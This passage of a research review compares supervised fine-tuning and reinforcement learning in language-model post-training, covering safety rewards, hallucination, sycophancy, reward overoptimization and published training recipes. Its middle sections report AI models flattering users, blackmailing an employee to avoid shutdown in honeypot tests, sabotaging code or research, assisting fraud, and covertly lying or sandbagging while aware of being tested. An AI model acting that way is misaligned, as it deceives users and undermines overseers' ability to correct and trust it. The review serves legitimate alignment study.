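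In their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, the SFT stage teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the RL stage, one reward model scores the response's helpfulness *h* from 0 to 1, another scores its safety *s* from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The table shows how this works with invented scores for one risky request.

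| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mostly general advice with one borderline detail | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| General advice with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

A reward for correct refusals would give the bare refusal the maximum score. The product gives it a score near zero, which encourages the policy to produce responses that are useful as well as safe. Demonstrations can show good responses of this kind, but the SFT loss doesn't measure how much worse a serious violation is than a slight one.

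To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and graded four responses to each. The model with the new training was safer on requests with both good and bad uses, and about as safe on the rest. On malicious requests, its safe responses scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which by definition gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

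Yuan and colleagues' comparison of two safety methods is well controlled, but they replaced the demonstrations and the reward together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each stage.

Results on open reasoning models favor RL somewhat more. *Beyond SFT* (2025) fine-tuned models on three public sets of safety demonstrations and found that this could lower accuracy on science and mathematics tests. RL improved safety more consistently, including on the structurally different Granite models. The loss of accuracy varied with the dataset, so some of it reflects poor demonstrations, which a developer could replace without using RL.

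Demonstrations from a safer teacher don't fully solve the problem either. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used strong reasoning models to write safety demonstrations for weaker ones. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts, but students could still keep unsafe behavior from their base models. The training loss may be one reason. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) notes that this kind of SFT gives reciting a rule the same importance as the analysis that follows, so a student may learn to quote a policy better than to apply it.

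### Why imitation might teach a model to make things up

Unlike refusal, honesty depends on what a model knows as well as on what it should say. In a 2023 talk, John Schulman of OpenAI argued that this difference makes RL necessary. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) sets out the argument in more detail. It applies to questions that a model must answer from memory, not to creative requests or to tasks such as summarization, where the prompt contains the information.

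Suppose a demonstration states the birthplace of an obscure poet. If the model has already learned this fact, SFT trains it to report facts it has learned. If it hasn't, SFT still makes the answer more probable. The model may just memorize the fact, which does little harm or good. But SFT is useful only when it changes how the model answers new questions, and the behavior that generalizes here is naming a plausible town whenever someone asks where a poet was born. The person writing the demonstration can't avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

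The SFT loss adds to the problem. Improbable tokens contribute the most to the loss, so facts that a model hasn't learned have a large influence on its training.

In RL, the model writes its own answers and loses reward for bad guesses. Let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong one −*c* and "I don't know" *a*. A model that is right with probability *p* earns more by answering than by abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,c > a, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{a+c}{1+c}$$

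If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 3 and abstaining earns nothing, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75 percent. The model's own successes and failures show which questions it can answer correctly, so no one has to identify them in advance.

The formula also shows that RL can encourage guessing. A common verifiable reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Then *a* and *c* are both zero, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. Goldberg recommends a high reward for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for errors, but warns that the balance is hard to get right. If the reward for abstaining is too high, the model will abstain on questions it could answer.

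With a learned reward model, the threshold works only if the reward model can detect wrong answers. A reward model that hasn't learned the poet's birthplace can't penalize an invented one. Human raters have the same difficulty unless they look up the answer.

Even on this account, RL needs help from SFT, because it can't reward "I don't know" if the model never writes it. Goldberg therefore suggests first teaching the response with some demonstrations, then using RL to teach the model when to give it. This would make the two methods complements.

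The argument also applies to models trained on another model's answers. A model trained to copy GPT-4 will be trained to state facts that GPT-4 has learned but it hasn't. It may also learn to claim ignorance of a fact it had already learned, because GPT-4 lacked that fact.

### Experiments on invented facts

A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that labelers found more invented facts in InstructGPT's answers than in those of the SFT models. The prompts in those tasks supplied the information needed, so the results do not test Goldberg's argument, which concerns what a model recalls from memory. The results do show that RL from human preferences can leave a model less faithful to its source than SFT alone.

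Fine-tuning all of a model's weights can add missing facts to what it knows, which is one reason to doubt that SFT teaches it to guess. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by sorting factual questions by whether a model could already answer them, then varying the share of unknown facts in the SFT data. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned them, it made more mistakes on questions it could previously answer. Stopping SFT early avoided most of these added mistakes.

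This supports the argument's main premise, but the harm came largely from training long enough to fit the unfamiliar answers. A developer can limit that harm without RL by stopping training sooner or leaving those examples out.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that a model tends to respond to unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in its training data did. SFT can therefore teach a model to invent confident answers if those examples contain confident answers, or to abstain if they contain "I don't know".

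In R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues proposed in 2023, the developer first asks the model every question in the training set and compares its answers with the correct ones. The demonstrations then express certainty where the model was right and uncertainty where it was wrong. SFT on this data teaches the model to decline questions it is likely to get wrong, including questions from tasks outside the training set.

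These results undermine Goldberg's conclusion that honest answers require RL. A developer can find out much of what a model knows by asking it questions, and write demonstrations to match. But these demonstrations suit only the model the developer tested, and they go out of date as training changes what it knows. RL keeps testing the current model because it learns from the model's latest answers.

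Preference training can also make answers more accurate when the labels are based on factual accuracy. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) had Llama 2 7B write several answers, ranked them automatically by estimated accuracy, and trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO. Compared with Llama 2's chat version, the new model made 58 percent fewer factual errors in biographies and 40 percent fewer in answers to medical questions. The chat version had been trained with RLHF, so training on ordinary human preferences had left many errors that training on accuracy preferences could remove. The study used DPO, but the same labels could train a reward model.

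### Flattery and the limits of a learned score

What raters prefer matters just as much when they like something they shouldn't. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants tended to flatter their users. They praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

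They then analyzed human preference data and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the features that best predicted which response people would choose. Both people and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written response that endorsed a user's mistake to one that corrected it. Training a policy on such preferences can therefore reward flattery.

Reward-model RL was only part of the cause of the flattery. Some forms increased as the researchers optimized responses against a reward model, but others did not, and flattery was present before RL began, so pretraining and SFT must have contributed. People agree with and flatter each other in ordinary text, and those who write SFT demonstrations may do the same.

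Changing the reward can quickly make the problem worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward signal that limited flattery.

Flattery reflects a bias in what people prefer, but a policy can also exploit the reward model's errors in predicting those preferences, as it did in Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimized summaries. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have been too expensive, they used a large reward model as the standard of true quality, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and ran RL against the smaller ones.

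As RL continued, the learned score kept rising while true quality rose and then fell. Its change from the starting level roughly followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where *d* measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and β was smaller for larger reward models. By this formula, true quality peaks when *d* is e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level when *d* is e^(α/β), which is 2.7 times as far. In KL divergence that is 7.4 times the distance of the peak. Beyond that point, RL has made the model worse than it was after SFT.

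A KL penalty did not improve true quality at a given distance from the starting policy, so it helped only by keeping the policy from moving too far. Larger reward models and more preference data did improve true quality. The SFT loss that Liu, Lu and colleagues proposed adding to preference training addresses the same problem.

SFT has no learned score for the model to exploit, so a developer with an unreliable reward model has a reason to rely more on demonstrations. But if the demonstrations come from a model that flatters its users, the model trained on them will learn to flatter too.

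### Demonstrations that explain their reasons

Models can flatter users and invent facts in ordinary conversation. How they behave as agents, with tools and little supervision, is a harder problem. Anthropic tested this with fictional dilemmas called honeypots, which give a model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it. In one, an AI agent learns from a company's emails that an employee is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the employee in this scenario.

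In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in the training data. Most of the safety training for Claude 4 was RLHF on ordinary chat without tools. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. As this explanation predicts, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a research-sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

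The researchers first used Claude to generate thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, and ran SFT on responses in which the assistant behaved well. They then varied the responses. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior on three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| SFT data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
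| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the first dataset produced only a small improvement, even though every response in it showed the right action. The researchers then added instructions about ethics and openness to the prompt when generating data, so that the responses would also explain the right action, and removed those instructions before training. OpenAI had used the same method to teach models its safety policy.

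The advice data differed most from the tests. In each chat, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gave thoughtful advice. Claude had no tools and faced no dilemma of its own. This dataset worked as well on the honeypots as one 28 times larger that was designed to resemble them. It also led to the best overall score on a broader automated test of misbehavior.

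Much of this success came from the quality of the responses. Claude wrote a first answer, then revised it using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of 1 percent, hardly better than with no additional training. Leaving out a similar revision of the users' questions raised the rate only to 2 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

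When Kutasov and colleagues selected training responses by the score of the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF, SFT worked even less well than in the run that reached 15 percent. They believe that this reward model, like Claude at the time, was bad at identifying good behavior in these situations. RL against the same reward model would probably have had the same weakness. In this case, better demonstrations could provide information about good behavior that the learned reward lacked.

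### Documents, stories and later RL

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. This is likelihood training, like SFT, but not instruction tuning, because the texts are not responses to instructions. With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

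Documents taught the constitution better than chats containing the same information. The researchers suggest that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents in pretraining and learns from chats mainly how to use it. If a chat contains an answer that the model doesn't know, the model may learn that the assistant makes things up. Schulman and Goldberg had the same concern about SFT. Teaching the facts through documents first would avoid this problem.

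To test whether these effects survive RL, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only ordinary SFT. The other three trained first on the constitutional documents, then on ordinary SFT data, harmless responses, or answers about the model's values. All four then went through RL in settings designed to make them less harmful. The benefits of the documents and the better SFT data persisted, and misbehavior continued to fall during RL, even in the version with only ordinary SFT.

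Kutasov and colleagues call the relation a positive interaction because the final models were better. But two methods can produce a better final model without being complements, and when misbehavior rates approach zero, their classification as complements can depend on whether one measures effects in percentage points or log-odds.

The researchers did most of their experiments with SFT because it is faster, but similar prompts had similar effects in RL with suitable rewards. This suggests that the content and variety of the training data mattered more here than the choice of method. Variety also helped within RL, where adding tool descriptions and more complex instructions to chat-based training made the honeypot scores improve faster, even though the tools were never useful for the task.

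### Does good behavior carry over?

RL can also produce broad improvements without earlier training on special documents. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of data on traits such as honesty, humility about uncertain claims and openness to correction to OpenAI's ordinary RL training. The prompts were realistic conversations in which a user's situation put pressure on one of these traits. Compared with a model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of RL computation, the new model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception, flattery and cheating on tasks.

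These traits can't be checked mechanically, so the reward presumably relied on a model's judgment. If so, the fall in flattery suggests that flattery in RLHF results from what the reward model scores highly, and that RL can reduce it when the reward is higher for honest answers.

The improvements extended to subjects not covered in the training. A model trained on these traits only in health conversations became less deceptive on other subjects, and one trained without health or science conversations still did better on health tests. The models were also harder to push towards harmful behavior with hostile prompts, but responded normally to prompts asking for helpful behavior.

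Jagadeesh and colleagues used SFT to attack two models, fine-tuning them on bad medical advice and measuring how far the damage spread. The model trained with RL on beneficial traits resisted much better outside medicine. But the other model had no RL, so ordinary RL might have given some of the same protection. The models' starting points had also been through earlier training, so the experiment tests what RL adds rather than whether it can replace SFT.

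Kutasov and colleagues caution that their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic autonomous action, and that their methods may work less well as models become more capable.

Some of the measured effects were narrow. Training on dilemmas that resembled the tests lowered the measured rate of misbehavior but didn't improve scores on a separate audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas. Training on the advice data worked better, but only in the situations the researchers tested.

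New failures keep appearing in such situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as agents. These models were trained in several stages, so the failures don't show which stage was at fault.

A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* applied SFT and then RL to o3 and o4-mini, using a written policy against covert actions such as lying, falsifying work or deliberately underperforming. On 26 unfamiliar kinds of test, covert actions became much less common but did not disappear. The models' awareness of being tested probably caused part of the improvement, and later training for other abilities reversed some of the improvement.

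## What developers' published training recipes show

The best-documented recipes for complete assistants combine SFT with RL, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their safety training. These recipes are observational evidence of what developers found worth paying for, at a scale that few controlled experiments reach. But developers usually add stages in sequence and rarely retrain the model with one stage left out. As with InstructGPT, the scores after each stage are therefore not enough to determine whether two stages are substitutes or complements.

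Nearly every stage in a published recipe will appear to help, partly because of selection. Developers adjust the data for each stage while tracking a set of benchmarks, and they have little reason to keep a stage that doesn't raise the scores.

### Tülu 3 and its successors

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports the data, code and scores for every stage of a pipeline built on Llama 3.1 base models. The first stage, SFT, used about 939,000 prompts. The second used a version of DPO that corrects for response length, trained on pairs judged by GPT-4o, some of which included the SFT model's own responses. The third used PPO on about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following, with a verifiable reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The final pipeline does not use RL against a learned reward model.

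| Benchmark | 8B, SFT | 8B, DPO | 8B, final | 405B, SFT | 405B, DPO | 405B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
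| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

Preference training raised the chat score by about 20 points at both sizes, while RL with the verifiable reward added less than 2. On MATH, the pattern depended on model size. DPO gave the 8-billion-parameter model most of its gain, but it lowered the largest model's score by 3.5 points before RL raised it by 7.4. Safety scores fell after DPO at both sizes, so preference training doesn't always make a model safer.

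Some of these gains came from new data rather than a new method. About 65,000 prompts with checkable constraints, such as a required number of paragraphs, were used only after SFT. They may account for much of the smaller model's 8-point IFEval gain from DPO. More SFT on the same prompts would have been a useful comparison.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues also tried reward-model RL. They started from an early SFT model with an average score of 55.7 and trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. PPO against a learned reward model scored 54.5 and 55.5 with two different settings, ordinary DPO scored 55.2, and the best run of length-corrected DPO scored 57.3. Most of the preference methods they tried on this data did not improve on SFT.

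Lambert and colleagues later compared PPO with DPO on their own preference data, and PPO scored slightly lower. PPO also used about 14 times as much machine time, running for about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO ran for 4 hours on one. They had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and they acknowledge that more tuning might have raised PPO's scores. They chose DPO because it needed less compute, so their choice is weak evidence that RL from a reward model adds little.

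The same institute used this three-stage approach again for OLMo 2 (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept the order of SFT, DPO and RL in *Olmo 3*, and report gains at each stage for their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. They believe the contrast between good and bad responses in the DPO data extends the model's reasoning beyond what SFT can teach and prepares it for RL. That would fit the finding that RL helps most when a model can already solve many problems at least occasionally.

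The best model in this family, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, scored 69.1 on AlpacaEval 2, 93.8 on IFEval and 96.2 on MATH. The OLMo 2 model of the same size had scored 38.0, 85.8 and 49.2. The base model, the data and the use of long written reasoning all changed, so the gains can't be attributed to any single training stage.

The institute also released models trained with RL directly from the Olmo 3 base, without SFT or DPO. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists four versions with different rewards, for mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mixture. However, the base model had already been trained on some demonstrations of the kind SFT provides, because Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and reasoning traces into the last part of its training to prepare it for later stages.

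### DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large model without SFT

The best-known attempt to do without SFT at scale is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained it from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base, using GRPO with 16 answers per question. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. They skipped SFT because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They also avoided learned reward models for reasoning, having found that policies exploit them in long RL runs.

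Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model's answers grew much longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches. Training avoided a cold start because the base model could already solve some problems. If all problems were equally hard, a model with 15.6 percent accuracy would have a 93 percent chance of solving a given problem at least once in 16 attempts. The prompt also described the required format, which demonstrations would otherwise have had to teach.

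R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, the two main languages of its pretraining data. Its reward did not depend on whether a person could follow the text. The model was also a poor general assistant, since its RL covered only reasoning tasks.

DeepSeek-R1's training fixed these faults in four stages. The first was SFT on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The second was RL with rule-based rewards. One of these was for the share of words in the right language, and it made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. The third was another round of SFT, on selected answers from the RL model and other material, such as writing. It used about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The last was RL with both rule-based rewards and learned reward models.

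| Benchmark | R1-Zero (RL only) | First SFT | First RL | Second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult chat requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |

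The model trained only on the small demonstration set scored about 25 points higher than R1-Zero on instruction following and chat, but 19 points lower on AIME. RL then closed most of the gap in mathematics and barely changed instruction following. On the Chinese olympiad, the final R1 still scored 9 points below R1-Zero.

For AIME, the paper reports all four scores needed to calculate the interaction between SFT and RL. RL added 62.3 points to the base model and 15.0 to the SFT model, so the interaction is 74.0 − 59.0 − 77.9 + 15.6 = −47.3 points, or −2.3 in log-odds. SFT and RL were strong substitutes on this test. However, the two RL runs were not identical. Guo and colleagues also mention training other models on reasoning that R1-Zero had discovered, so the demonstrations may have carried some of RL's gains into the SFT model. The reward was also verifiable, and such rewards work best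 in mathematics.

### Where learned reward models came in

DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, then kept only pairs with a clear difference and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. They trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. The final RL stage ran for 1,700 steps but used the preference rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them could lead the policy to exploit the reward models' errors.

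That final stage raised AlpacaEval 2 by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7, far more than it raised mathematics scores. Most of this gain probably came from the learned rewards, because the earlier RL stage, which used only rule-based rewards, raised AlpacaEval 2 by just 5.7 points and lowered Arena-Hard by 3.8. But part of the gain may be specific to these tests. DeepSeek-V3 judged the pairs for the helpfulness model using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the policy was trained to do well on judgments similar to those later used to score it.

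R1 therefore gives some large-scale evidence for RL with AI preferences after extensive SFT. It doesn't show how the same reward models would have affected R1-Zero.

### Eight stages in Rufus-Air

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer pipeline from Amazon. It applies SFT and then seven RL stages to GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters. The table gives one target benchmark for each RL stage. Stages with similar rewards used different tasks.

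| RL stage | Source of the reward | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Answer checks | GPQA (science) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Program tests | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Code checks and a model as judge | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| General agent | Rule-based checks | MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| Coding agent | Program tests | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
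| Search agent | A model comparing the answer with a known one | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | Learned reward model | Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

SFT used 9.01 million samples from public datasets and took about 13 days on 512 GPUs, the largest expense the researchers could account for. They reject the idea that SFT is only a warm-up for RL. Before any RL, their SFT model beat the official GLM-4.5-Air assistant, which had been through RL, by 24 points on IFBench and 6.6 on the 2025 AIME, though it trailed by 5.7 on GPQA.

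The SFT data came largely from other models, including DeepSeek-R1, so this stage passed on results of earlier RL. The run was longer than necessary, since test scores levelled off within the first of three passes through the data, and the researchers continued from a checkpoint partway through the second. This agrees with the experiments in which extra SFT lowered the loss without producing a better starting point.

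SFT also made the RL stages easier to run. At the start of coding RL, 98 to 100 percent of answers already had the required format, so the stage needed no separate format reward. In reasoning RL, the researchers dropped problems that the model never solved or solved more than 80 percent of the time, since neither provides much signal. A stronger SFT model changes which problems remain.

Chang and colleagues put RLHF last in training because a learned reward is the easiest to exploit, and they wanted to limit how long the policy trained against it. They use "RLHF" to mean RL against any learned reward model, and the one they chose was a public model with 8 billion parameters. They used it to make answers concise, helpful and harmless where no rule could check them. Training against it improved the writing of a much larger policy, as one would expect if judging text is easier than generating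 it.

But the reward model couldn't reliably judge whether a response met several complicated constraints, so the researchers left out prompts about instruction following and tool use. When they tried a more varied set of prompts, the reward rose slowly while performance on science and instruction following got worse. The prompts that worked best came from a collection with short responses, averaging fewer than 80 tokens. This is fairly direct evidence that a learned reward suits some tasks and harms others, although a stronger reward model might have worked on more of them.

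Part of the 14.4-point gain in creative writing may have come from RLHF undoing damage done by earlier training stages. Answers had grown longer during SFT and the earlier RL stages without becoming much more useful, and even after RLHF the model scored 53.0, compared with 60.3 for the official GLM-4.5-Air. The researchers first measured creative writing just before RLHF, so their scores can't show whether the earlier stages had damaged it.

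### When search agents skip SFT

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran something closer to a controlled experiment in *ACLArena*. They trained the base version of Qwen3 8B on mathematics, web-style search over Wikipedia, customer service for an online shop, and instruction following. For mathematics and instruction following, they used RL with verifiable rewards and no SFT. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME rose from 6.5 to 25.8 percent, and the IFEval score rose from 46.0 to 86.2 in a separate model trained only to follow instructions.

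The same approach failed for search. During RL, the share of responses in a valid format fell, and more responses hit the length limit. To search, the model must write a structured call with the tool's name and arguments, wait for the results, and continue. The base model hadn't learned this protocol, so it produced few valid searches for RL to reinforce. The researchers then started the search and customer-service stages with SFT on successful examples, and RL worked after that.

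With the same base model and RL algorithm, SFT was thus unnecessary for two skills and nearly a precondition for the others. The difference depended on what the base model could already do. It followed nearly half of the instructions in IFEval before any further training, much like the Qwen models that gained most from RL alone in the experiments with embedding-based rewards. A learned reward model might have provided some signal by grading the malformed searches, but it could not have supplied the missing protocol.

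### On-policy distillation

The four skills also interfered with one another. After the customer-service stage, accuracy on search questions fell from 45.2 to 14.6 percent, and the later stage of instruction following restored it only to 33.5. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried to recover the lost skills with on-policy distillation, a method that lies between SFT and RL. The student writes its own answer, as in RL, and a teacher then grades every token by how probable it would have made it. The loss is

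$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where π_T is the teacher's policy. If the student gives a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher only 5, that token contributes log 10, or about 2.3, to the estimated loss. An ordinary verifiable reward gives one number for an answer of thousands of tokens, whereas the teacher gives a signal at each of them, even in a failed answer. The student also learns from its own mistakes, which SFT on a teacher's answers doesn't allow.

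Adding up the terms shows how close this is to reward-model RL. Minimizing the loss is the same as maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_T(y \mid x)\big] + H(\pi_\theta)$$

This is the objective in Swamy and colleagues' first theorem, with the teacher acting as the reward model and its log-probability as the reward. The best possible student is a copy of the teacher. SFT on the teacher's answers has the same ideal result, but the two methods penalize different failures when the student doesn't fully match the teacher.

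Suppose the teacher uses two good search strategies equally often and the student uses one of them 99 percent of the time. The on-policy loss is 0.64 and rises to at most 0.69 if the student drops the second strategy completely. The corresponding SFT loss, excluding the teacher's entropy, is 1.61 and grows without limit as the student's use of the second strategy approaches zero. On-policy distillation therefore does little to bring back a strategy that the student has stopped using.

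The plain version collapsed in the search task. The teacher gave very low probabilities to some of the student's tokens, including the ones that end an answer, and eventually every response ran to the length limit. Wang, Wang and colleagues fixed this by adding the SFT-like direction of the KL divergence wherever the teacher's predictions were uncertain. They then used the checkpoint from each of the four stages as the teacher for the skill trained in that stage.

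| Model | AIME 2026 | Search questions | Customer service | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each skill right after its own stage | 25.8 | 45.2 | 34.0 | 84.8 |
| After all four stages | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Then SFT on specialists' answers instead | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |

Distillation fully restored the model's search ability and most of its mathematics ability, with little loss in other skills. SFT did slightly better on search and mathematics but lowered the IFEval score by 31 points. The comparison isn't exact, because SFT used different teachers and far more data, but the result fits the finding that training on a model's own responses causes less forgetting.

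### Has distillation replaced a stage of reinforcement learning?

Several recent model reports describe on-policy distillation, and *ACLArena* summarizes five of them. GLM-5 uses it as a final refinement, to recover abilities lost in earlier stages. Nemotron-Cascade 2 takes its teachers from the best checkpoints of its own RL stages. In both cases, distillation follows other training and preserves its results. DeepSeek-V4 uses it as the main way to merge several expert models into one. This may replace a final RL stage covering every skill, but the experts must first acquire those skills.

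On-policy distillation most clearly saves computation when a developer already has a strong teacher model. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, cites a Qwen team result where it reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computation of RL. In that setting, distillation can replace RL for the student, but the developer still depends on whatever training produced the teacher, as with SFT on answers from RLHF-trained teachers.

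### The division of labor

Verma describes a common view that SFT teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and RL with verifiable rewards teaches judgment. The recipes broadly support this. SFT supplied readable reasoning in R1 and valid tool calls in *ACLArena*. Rule-based rewards produced large gains in mathematics and code. Preference training in Tülu 3 and the stages with learned reward models in R1 and Rufus-Air had their greatest effect on chat.

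DeepSeek says that where no reliable reward exists, as with writing, it creates supervised data with human annotators and runs RL for only a few hundred steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 also ends with a light RL stage, which follows SFT on answers from specialist models and targets safety, style and needless refusals. These recipes suggest that a learned reward is worth using sparingly near the end of training, when the model is already competent and only qualities that are hard to check still need work.

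The roles of the training stages overlap. Rufus-Air's SFT model scored about 90 percent on AIME, and reasoning RL didn't raise that further. DPO improved the smaller Tülu 3 model's mathematics more than the verifiable reward did. R1-Zero learned its format from a prompt and a reward. Tülu 3 also trained on preferences before verifiable rewards. This order may be safer with DPO than with a learned reward model, since DPO trains on fixed responses and the policy can't keep generating new ones that exploit the reward model's errors.

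### Habit, cost and secrecy

Recipes may be similar because developers built on earlier work rather than finding the same answer independently. Tülu 3 extended the InstructGPT sequence, and OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 extended Tülu 3. Rufus-Air took part of its coding data from the Olmo 3 collection. Chang and colleagues put reasoning before instruction following based on their earlier experiments. They describe the whole order as one that worked, with no evidence that it is the best.

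Limits on compute and money explain other choices. Tülu 3 uses DPO instead of reward-model RL largely because PPO took much more machine time. Chang and colleagues stopped training their coding agent when its compute budget ran out, so its small gain doesn't show how much RL could have achieved. Demonstrations also cost some developers more than others. A team that can download millions of them will use more SFT than one that must pay people to write them, even if both know exactly how much each method helps.

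Secrecy limits the evidence most for recipes that depend heavily on human preferences. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that developers had not released the post-training data for any of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers. The open recipes rely heavily on public datasets and on judgments made by models, and Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation. Companies with millions of users can collect preferences that these teams can't, so reward-model RL may be more useful to them than the published recipes suggest.
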